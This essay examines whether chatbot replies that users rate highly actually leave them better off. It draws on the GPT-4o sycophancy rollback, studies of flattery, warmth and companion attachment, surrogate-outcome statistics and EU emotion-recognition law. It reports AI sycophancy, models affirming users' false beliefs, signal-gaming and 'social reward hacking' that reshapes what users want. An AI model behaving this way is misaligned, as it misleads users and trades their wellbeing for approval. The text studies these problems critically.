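Stronger training on the same ratings can make a model much more flattering. In a common form of RLHF, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the model's original odds of giving one reply over another by exp(k × reward gap), where k is how strongly training favors higher-reward replies. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than a correction. With the same rater bias, the model would agree 29% of the time if k were 1 and 65% of the time if k were 4. A lower k would limit the flattery,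 but the model would also learn less of what the raters were right to prefer.

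## Do chatbot replies that users like leave them better off?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

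The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The post gives no measurements of how much each change contributed, so we can't tell whether the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

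OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the usual tests, including maths, coding and chat. A small group of trial users seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between replies and how they used it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later said was the wrong decision.

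The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the flattery because it measured whether they liked the replies, and the update had added the same kind of signal to the training. A larger trial would only have given stronger evidence that users liked the replies.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help with advice people come to regret, but not with flattery they never recognise. For example, a man whose chatbot told him he was right to stop speaking to his brother may still be satisfied with that advice ten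 years later.

### Flattery and quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and her colleagues tested how flattering advice affects people's quarrels. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone in a quarrel whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In a third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation about a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical.

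The table shows the difference, in points on a 1-to-7 scale, between the answers of people who got flattering replies and those of people who got critical ones.

| | Imagined quarrel, experiment 1 | Imagined quarrel, experiment 2 | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
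| Wish to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People liked the flattering replies better, but those replies made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. A developer who chose between the two kinds of reply by users' ratings would have chosen flattery in all three experiments.

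In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery affected their judgement about equally in both cases. They also often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. The gap of 0.49 points for people's own quarrels could therefore mean that flattery made them less willing to make peace, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

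Willingness to apologise is also an imperfect measure of what is good for someone. A crowd had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody established who was to blame in the real ones, where the chatbot heard only one side. A woman who decides not to apologise to a bullying partner may be better off. The researchers also asked about people's intentions immediately after the conversation, so we don't know whether they made up. The experiments are strong evidence that people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, but weaker evidence that the agreement harmed them.

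People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people who talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites one in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. This gives people some protection against careless advice, but a chatbot can usually find good-sounding reasons for what a user already wants to do.

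### Warmth and mistakes

A chatbot could in principle be kind to people without telling them they are right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer changes only its tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

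The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions were wrong more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the average increase for each type of question was below 9.

The gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user said they were sad. That is about 119 extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions, compared with about 74 when the user mentioned no feelings. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells them they are right.

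Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether retraining itself had damaged the models by training three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer. The warm versions also kept their scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest model scored somewhat lower on general knowledge. As with the GPT-4o update, a developer who ran only the usual tests could easily have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than retraining it.

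The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, and few people announce that they are sad before asking a trivia question. Medical questions are more realistic, since the woman with the sick father is likely to mention how she feels, and a wrong answer about his symptoms could do real harm. But the researchers did not measure what happens to users or whether users prefer the warm replies, and they tested only one common way of making a model warmer. They suggest training on replies that disagree kindly, as a skilled therapist might, but have not shown that this preserves accuracy.

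### Company for lonely people

A chatbot's warmth may itself benefit someone who is lonely. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. These conversations helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion reported better emotional and general well-being than students who were not given the app.

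These benefits are real, at least by people's own reports. Some of the students' improvement may have come from expecting the app to help, since the other students had nothing similar. In another study in the review, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. That comparison somewhat favoured the human, because the pairs had met briefly in person and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

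Whether a chatbot leaves someone better off depends a lot on what it replaces. For a lonely man, an evening of chatting with it may be better than an evening of videos but worse than an evening with a friend. He could give the chatbot the same high rating whichever one it replaced.

The largest early trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

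On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But people chose how long to chat. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may chat more and feel lonelier because of the breakup, which his starting score would not reflect.

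The random assignment makes the comparison between voice and text more informative, though the result is still hard to interpret. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the voices also led people to talk for longer. They talked for 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, compared with 4.4 with text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any effect the voices had by making people talk more. Because the conversations were short, the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

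Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose themselves, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Less dependence therefore doesn't necessarily mean less loneliness.

Longer studies give more reason for concern, but they do not assign people to use a chatbot. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes a 12-month survey of 2,149 people in four countries, of whom 979 completed all four rounds. Repeated surveys can show whether chatbot use comes before an increase in loneliness, but something else, such as losing a job, could still cause both. *Living with AI Companions* (September 2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because people interact less with other people. If so, rating individual replies would not reveal the harm, because a user could enjoy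 every conversation while gradually ceasing to call her friends.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran trials that tracked people's enjoyment and attachment separately. They varied the relationship-seeking behavior of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or expressing interest in the user's life. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that made the model friendlier when added to its internal activity and colder and more formal when subtracted. The five resulting versions ranged from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the unaltered model at 0.

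In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional topics or politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 7.4 points out of 100 on average, but not significantly more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points). The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth. A developer who relied on first impressions would have greatly overestimated how much more engaging people would find the relationship-seeking versions later on.

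Meanwhile, people became more attached. Their ratings of how sad they felt when their conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But people felt less understood over time, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers contrast this with a healthy friendship, in which the early excitement fades but people come to understand each other better.

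Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged, as they can in addiction. The results do suggest this, but the divergence was mild. Engagement with the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month (19 × 0.17). Engagement with the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or nearly 4 points. So more than half of the narrowing of the gap between them came from rising engagement with the cold versions.

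The rise in sadness may also have a more ordinary explanation, since it came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. People are often sad on the last day of a holiday, even if they enjoyed the first days more. The wish for future AI companionship is better evidence of wanting, although someone who says they would like a companion may still be able to stop using one.

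The researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health from four weeks of use, even though participants found the conversations engaging and were sad to lose them. This doesn't mean that the chatbot harmed them. Many may have had little to gain, because they were chosen to resemble the general population and not because they were lonely.

Users liked moderately friendly versions more than very friendly ones, so a company training for appeal would have a reason to avoid making its model too friendly. That would do little to prevent attachment, because attachment was also highest with the moderately friendly versions. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score 0.28 on their scale, making it friendlier than the unaltered Llama model, and that new models have become friendlier each year.

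### When a relationship changes what a user wants

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a system with this kind of influence cannot treat its user's preferences as a fixed target. Developers usually assume that a person has goals before she uses the system, and that her feedback shows how well it meets them. Kirk and colleagues think that a lasting relationship with an AI can change both the goals and the feedback.

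Suppose a woman rates a chatbot's reply 6 out of 10 in her first week of using it. After a month she has grown fond of the chatbot, and she rates an equally good reply 8. Training on her ratings would reward whatever made her fond of it, even though the replies haven't improved. She may also now want a long conversation every evening, which she didn't before. If the chatbot is rewarded for long conversations, it has earned more reward by changing what she wants, much as the imagined system did with Bob and his conspiracy theories.

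"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" calls this "social reward hacking": an AI uses social cues to shape what users want and how they judge the AI, in ways that earn it short-term rewards at the expense of users' long-term well-being. This can happen without the developer or the user intending it. The paper predicts that the problem will grow as chatbots remember more about their users and do more for them, because people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to.

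The later trials support this argument only in part. Talking to a relationship-seeking model made people more attached and more interested in AI companionship, so it seems to have changed what they wanted. But their fondness did not noticeably inflate their ratings. They found the friendly versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and less engaging as time went on. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations did not change the ratings either. Four weeks may be too short for the predicted effect to appear, and few participants had sought out a companion.

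Like the teenager with the piano lessons, people may later be glad that their preferences changed. A shy man might start talking to a chatbot because it is easier than talking to people, and gain enough confidence to join a choir. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues accept that AI could help people become more like the person they want to be. But people may be just as glad of a chatbot's influence when it mainly keeps them talking to the chatbot.

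They propose judging such relationships by three psychological needs: competence (being able to do things well), autonomy (making one's own choices) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). A developer could then ask whether the shy man sees more of other people than he did a year ago, as well as whether he likes his chatbot. This gives the developer a measure that doesn't shift whenever the man's preferences do. It also assumes a view of welfare close to an objective list, so the man would count as missing something if he stopped seeing people, even if he sincerely said he was happier with the chatbot.

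## Under what conditions can an AI system rely on these signals?

A developer has to wait a year to learn whether a shy man sees more people than he did a year earlier, but can collect his smiles and ratings within seconds. Using these quick signals in place of the slow outcome can be reasonable, and past failures suggest four conditions for doing so.

### Four conditions

The developer has to specify what the signal is supposed to measure. Facebook's emoji weights rewarded posts for provoking any strong feeling, including anger. If its engineers had written down that they wanted to measure how much readers enjoyed a post, the weight on the angry face would have looked wrong from the start. A useful specification also includes when the effect should appear and who judges it. A developer can check whether a user is "less distressed an hour later, by her own report", but it is hard to say what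 would count as failing to produce "user happiness".

The signal also has to be calibrated to the person and the situation. A system is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of being upset, about 70% are upset. It can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group. Suppose 1,000 people get a score of 70%. Of the 800 speaking their first language, 640 are upset, and of the 200 speaking another language, 60 are upset. The total of 700 matches the score, but the true rates are 80% and 30%. For a man who smiles when he is frustrated, even the correct rate for his group is little help. The system would need some of his own answers about how he feels to compare with his expressions.

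The third condition is that the signal predicts a later outcome the person endorses. Hearts predicted which Meta AI users would come back, but those users had not said they wanted to. Endorsement after the event is weak evidence if the system helped produce it, as with the man who is still pleased ten years later that his chatbot took his side against his brother. Asking people beforehand is safer. The woman with the sick father might say she wants to understand the prognosis and to reach him in time, and a week later she can say whether she did.

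Finally, the system must not gain from altering the signal, and developers must not train it heavily on the signal. A hospital that films children's faces to choose between two puppet shows can probably learn which one they enjoy more. If it trained a robot for months to make the same children smile, it would risk the robot gaming the signal, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye, or changing what the children like, as happened with Bob.

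Few systems will fully meet all four conditions, and how much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. A music player that skips a song when the listener grimaces needs very little validation, because the listener can easily go back to the song.

### When smiles go up and welfare goes down

The third condition is easy to mistake for a correlation. Suppose a new reply style raises the share of users who smile from 30% to 40%, and each smile goes with a gain in welfare of 0.2. The style also costs every user 0.05, perhaps because it leaves out an unwelcome fact. The change in average welfare is

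0.10 × 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.03

The developer would correctly find that smiling users do better than unsmiling ones under both styles, and that the new style produces more smiles. But users are still worse off under the new style, which would have to raise the share of users who smile by more than 25 percentage points to benefit them.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a quick measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. The best-known case comes from heart medicine. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so regulators approved drugs that suppressed them, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts. A later trial gave 755 patients one of two such drugs and 743 a placebo. The researchers stopped it early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times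 the risk of death, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with better surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes. The treatment must not make the surrogate worse. And among people with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment must do at least as well as those who did not. The new reply style fails only the third condition, because a smiling user who got it is 0.05 worse off than a smiling user who didn't.

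Showing that smiles themselves make people better off doesn't help much. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that a treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate (the measure used in place of the outcome) and the surrogate improves the outcome. An average can also hide harm to some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) mentions work on estimating the proportion of people a treatment harms even though their surrogate looks good.

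### Prentice's test and the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for a surrogate. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

W ⊥ Y | S

Here W is the treatment, Y the outcome, S the surrogate, and ⊥ means "is independent of". In the chatbot example, the condition means that users who smiled equally are doing equally well a month later, whichever reply style they got. This requires the whole effect of the style to pass through the smile. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls that a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and it is hard to imagine a chatbot's advice meeting it, because advice affects people mainly through what they do next.

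Several short-term measurements may together capture what one of them misses. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine them. They use one set of data to learn how early measurements predict the long-term outcome:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The index is the average outcome among people with given early results S and background characteristics X. Researchers then run an experiment, measure only the early results, and compare the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

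The method needs three assumptions. The treatment must be as good as randomly assigned after allowing for background characteristics. Prentice's condition must hold for the early measurements taken together. And the link between early measurements and outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the data used to learn it, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They illustrate the danger with advertising. If most past adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested in buying, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advert gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so its clicks don't predict sales in the same way. Also measuring how long people stay on the website would remove some of the error.

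Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Researchers had followed the participants for nine years, so the correct answer was known. The programme raised the employment rate by 6.4 percentage points on average over 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues learned the index from 13,725 people in three other places, then pretended to have only the first few quarters of data from Riverside.

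| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, anyone who assumed that the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%. The index came within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years early, even though the people in Riverside differed noticeably from those elsewhere and Riverside pushed participants to take any job while the other sites concentrated more on training. After only one quarter, however, the index greatly underestimated the effect.

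This is encouraging for a developer, but the Riverside problem was easier in two ways. First, early employment is an early part of the outcome itself, whereas a smile is a different kind of thing from a month that goes well. Second, nobody designed the job programme to score well on the index. A chatbot trained to raise the index could raise it without improving the outcome, as with any other signal, and comparability would then fail.

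Researchers cannot test the index's assumptions using only the two datasets from which it was built. They need at least one experiment that measures the treatment, the early signals and the final outcome in the same people. Athey and colleagues had such data for Riverside, so they could check whether the programme still predicted employment after accounting for the early measurements, which would violate the assumptions. It clearly did when they used three or fewer quarters of data. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed such tests. An AI company could similarly follow a random sample of users for six months after each major change to its model, and drop any early signal that stopped predicting how they were doing.

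### Inferring the state behind the behaviour

Even a well-tested index treats people as a source of predictive measurements. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) argues that developers should model the mental state that produced a behaviour. Its example is an imagined smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. She loves Doritos and used to limit how many she ate by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that she always finishes them and orders bigger bags. It predicts her eating very well, but she would rather not have it.

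"The Inversion Problem" compares behaviour to the echoes a submarine receives by sonar. To turn an echo's travel time into a distance, someone has to use physics and account for the temperature and salinity of the water. Working backwards like this is called inversion. Clicks and purchases need it too, although they already look like preferences. For example, if a pantry predicts what its owner will eat, more data on what she eats will improve its predictions without revealing what she wants to eat.

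An audit of Facebook found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers allowed for how interested the user was in the content. When asked directly, people valued the two groups' posts about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends did not show the same bias, and people seem to choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure increased the bias. The feed had apparently learned from people's quick reactions rather than from what they would have chosen with more thought. People may also have been unwilling to admit in a survey that they preferred their own group, but that would not easily explain the difference between the feed and the friend suggestions.

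Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. If people click on a kind of post constantly but rarely read it to the end, the clicks are probably impulsive. A company can also ask a small sample of users what they value, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. For example, if middle-aged owners of a smart pantry regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and teenage athletes don't, the pantry can treat the two groups differently without asking each owner.

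Search engines already do a simple version of this. Eye-tracking studies confirmed that people click on top results partly because of their position, so engineers correct for position when they use clicks to judge relevance.

The proposal is more a research programme than a method. Its authors say they know of no formal techniques that combine psychology and machine learning in the way they want. Psychologists can usually say which direction a bias goes but not how large it is, and correcting for a bias requires knowing its size. The relation between survey answers and behaviour must also stay the same after the company changes its product, which is the comparability assumption again. Finally, the proposal defines a person's preferences as what she would choose if she thought about it. The Twitter users who stopped to rate each tweet still asked for fewer posts from the other political side,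 so reflection may not produce the preferences a developer hopes for.

A partial inversion can still be useful. The pantry doesn't have to determine whether its owner truly wants Doritos, as long as it allows for two possible explanations of why she eats them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this uncertainty a "psychological uncertainty interval", by analogy with the margin of error in a poll.

### Asking, waiting and deferring

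What should a system do with a signal that leaves it unsure? Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, separates two jobs that developers often combine. One model should estimate how likely something is, as accurately as possible. The costs of being wrong should come in afterwards, when the system decides what to do. It should act if the probability is at least

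τ = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of acting when it shouldn't and c_FN the cost of failing to act when it should. Suppose a chatbot is deciding whether to pause an explanation because the user may be distressed. If an unnecessary pause costs 4 and ploughing on through real distress costs 6, it should pause when the probability of distress reaches 40%. The same probability can justify one response and not another, since offering a phone number costs much less than calling an ambulance. If developers build the costs into the training instead, Gans argues, the model may stop distinguishing cases that a later decision would need to keep apart. He accepts that this may be worth it if the people who use the probabilities find them too hard to apply.

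A chatbot can also ask, "Shall I go on?" If the irritation this causes counts as a harm of 0.5 and the user answers truthfully, asking is the best choice whenever the probability of distress is between about 8% and 88%. A scowl that gives a 14% chance of anger might therefore justify asking but not pausing, since carrying on has an expected harm of 0.84 (0.14 × 6) and pausing one of 3.44 (0.86 × 4). If the harm from asking were 1 instead, the chatbot would do better to carry on. Questions get more annoying with repetition, and some people will make up an answer on the spot, so a system can't ask about every change in expression.

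Waiting to act on an emotional signal is less risky when better evidence will arrive before anything irreversible happens. A chatbot that sees a woman crying can finish its sentence and read what she types next. It has less reason to wait if she has just described taking an overdose.

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, makes the case for deferring to the user. In its model, a robot is unsure whether an action would be good for a person, and it can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let her stop it. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that cancelling a trip would be worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Cancelling without asking has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant proposes cancelling and she always decides correctly, the expected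 value is 6, because the trip is cancelled only when that is good for her.

Deferring to the user becomes less valuable as her judgement gets worse. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value of deferring is 6 − 10e, so an assistant that considered only the outcome would do better to cancel without asking once she was wrong more than 40% of the time. A system that is certain what she wants also gains nothing by deferring, which makes false certainty dangerous. For example, the smile detector that counted one smile thirty times would be too confident to ask her. A rule that some decisions belong to the user, whatever the probabilities, protects her from this kind of error, and Dworkin's integrity view gives a reason for such a rule even where she often chooses badly.

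### Pain in people who can't describe it

Newborns and many people with advanced dementia can't report pain, and much of it would go untreated if doctors waited for them to do so. Nurses therefore use observational scales. On PAINAD, a scale for dementia, the nurse gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. FLACC, a scale for young children, does the same for face, legs, activity, crying and consolability. Both totals run from 0 to 10, but they are based on observable signs, so a 4 on either scale may not equal the 4 of an adult who rates her own pain out of 10.

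Computers can score part of this. A common formula, by the psychologists Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon, adds up the intensity of a few facial movements:

pain score = lowered brow + stronger of (raised cheek, tightened lid) + stronger of (wrinkled nose, raised upper lip) + closed eyes

Software can estimate each movement from video. PainChek, an Australian phone app for people with dementia, analyses the person's face, and the carer completes a checklist about the person's voice, movement and behaviour.

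Pain-detection tools meet these conditions better than most emotion recognition does. They measure something fairly narrow, and nearly everyone would endorse relief from pain as an outcome. A newborn in an incubator doesn't adjust its expression to impress others, and a monitor that only alerts a nurse isn't rewarded for changing that expression. The setting also often indicates how likely pain is. Suppose a scale flags 80% of people in pain and 20% of people who aren't. On a surgical ward where 60% of patients are in pain, a flagged patient is in pain 86% of the time. On a quiet afternoon in a care home where 5% of residents are in pain, a flagged resident is in pain only 17% of the time.

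However, a 2003 meta-analysis by Jennifer Labus and her colleagues found only a modest correlation between how much pain people report and how much their behaviour shows. Some of the gap comes from errors in the reports, and some arises because severe pain isn't always visible, especially when it has lasted for months. Researchers can't assume that the correlation is the same in people who can't speak. They usually test a new tool for such people against an older observational scale, which shows only whether the two observational methods agree.

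The signs are not specific to pain either. The infants who lost their cookie scowled without being injured, and a man with dementia who moans and pushes the nurse away may be frightened, constipated or cold. Software adds further errors. In 2019, Babak Taati and his colleagues found that face-tracking programs located facial features less accurately in older adults with dementia than in those without it.

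Treating suspected pain can help show whether it was causing a person's distress, a kind of check that is rarely available for emotion recognition. In a 2011 trial in Norwegian nursing homes, Bettina Husebø and her colleagues gave agitated residents with dementia painkillers according to a fixed protocol. These residents became less agitated than those who received their usual care, which suggests that some of the agitation had come from pain. But painkillers can also make people drowsy, so a resident who became calmer had not necessarily been in pain.

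Another trial shows how a treatment can make a signal of pain unreliable. Newborns grimace less if they taste sugar solution before a heel prick, so hospitals have used it for pain relief. In 2010, Rebeccah Slater and her colleagues reported that the sugar lowered babies' scores on an observational scale but did not significantly reduce the brain response to the prick, measured with EEG. The sugar may have reduced grimacing but not pain, as in the surrogate paradox. Or it may reduce suffering in a way this brain response doesn't capture, since the response is also a proxy. In either case, a hospital that trained an AI system to minimise grimaces would be relying on the least certain part of the evidence, which is whether fewer grimaces mean less pain.

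When people can speak, their own reports are usually better training labels than a doctor's opinion. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe how systems for assessing painful knees typically learn to predict clinicians' judgements, even though clinicians are more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients.

### What European law allows

Recital 18, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, lists happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction among emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. In the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, it also excludes detecting a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless someone uses this to infer an emotion.

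Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless their use is intended for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban covers selling such a system for this purpose as well as using it. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for violations at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

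The Act's reasons are partly scientific. The European Commission's *Recital 44* says that expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person, and it cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These are three of Barrett's four criteria, and the recital omits the fourth, validity, for which the evidence is weakest. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. For example, a job applicant who objects to having her expressions analysed by camera may not be hired.

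In February 2025 the European Commission explained how it interprets the ban in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines extend the ban to recruitment and probation periods, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, and limit it to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and the way a person types. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) traces this limit to the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. An employer who uses software to look for resentment in the wording of staff messages would therefore fall outside this ban, though data-protection and employment law may still prohibit this.

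That boundary is hard to defend on the recital's own grounds, because text can be as ambiguous as a facial expression and the employer has the same power over the worker in both cases. The exclusion for visible expressions leaves another gap. A restaurant that counted its cashiers' smiles and paid bonuses for them could claim that it was only detecting mouth movements. A court might well answer that the restaurant is using those movements to infer friendliness or good cheer, since it has no reason to pay for the movements themselves.

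Outside work and education, the Act regulates emotion recognition without banning it. A shop that reads emotions from customers' faces will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, 2 August 2028. Article 50(3) separately requires anyone who uses emotion recognition on people to tell them. This duty began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable.

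Data-protection law only partly covers data about emotions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to categories such as health data, but Fosch-Villaronga, Sears and Zard (2023) point out that it does not explicitly list data about emotions among them. A record that someone was sad on Tuesday might count as health data if it helps to diagnose depression, but otherwise perhaps not.

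MorphCast, which sells software that reads faces in meetings, responded to the ban by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Decoder. Its software rated a journalist who tried it during a meeting with her boss as mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested".

### Would perfect recognition be acceptable?

If a system never misread a face, the scientific reasons for the ban would no longer apply. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, aims to look beyond technical flaws to how tracking people's feelings affects them.

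A woman learns in a team meeting that a colleague has got the promotion she wanted. She feels a stab of envy, thinks of how hard he has worked, and congratulates him warmly. Her colleagues see only the congratulations. An AI system that read emotions perfectly would also record the envy, and could report it to her manager. The report would be accurate, but she would have lost control over which of her feelings other people learn about. People rely on that control constantly, to keep a friendship through a bad week or to stay polite to a rude customer.

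The record would also be unfair to the woman. Aristotle held, as Prégent explains, that people can't choose whether they get angry but can choose whether to stay angry. A system that reports a feeling when it first arises judges her on what she couldn't control and ignores how she responded. Feelings that look bad on a report can also be part of doing a job well. On the reading of Aristotle that Prégent presents, a brave person has to feel some fear because she has to appreciate the danger. A fire service that marked its crews down for fear would therefore favor people who don't recognize dangers such as a roof about to collapse.

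Workers would adapt to being monitored. According to The Decoder, Ellen Cushing, who reported on these products for *The Atlantic*, worries that if the software worked, it would give people a second job, "making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". Cabin crew and shop assistants already have to manage their expressions for customers, which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called emotional labour in 1983. But they can stop smiling when customers can't see them, and they can be privately furious while they smile. If a system could detect that fury, they would have to try to change what they felt, or face consequences if they failed.

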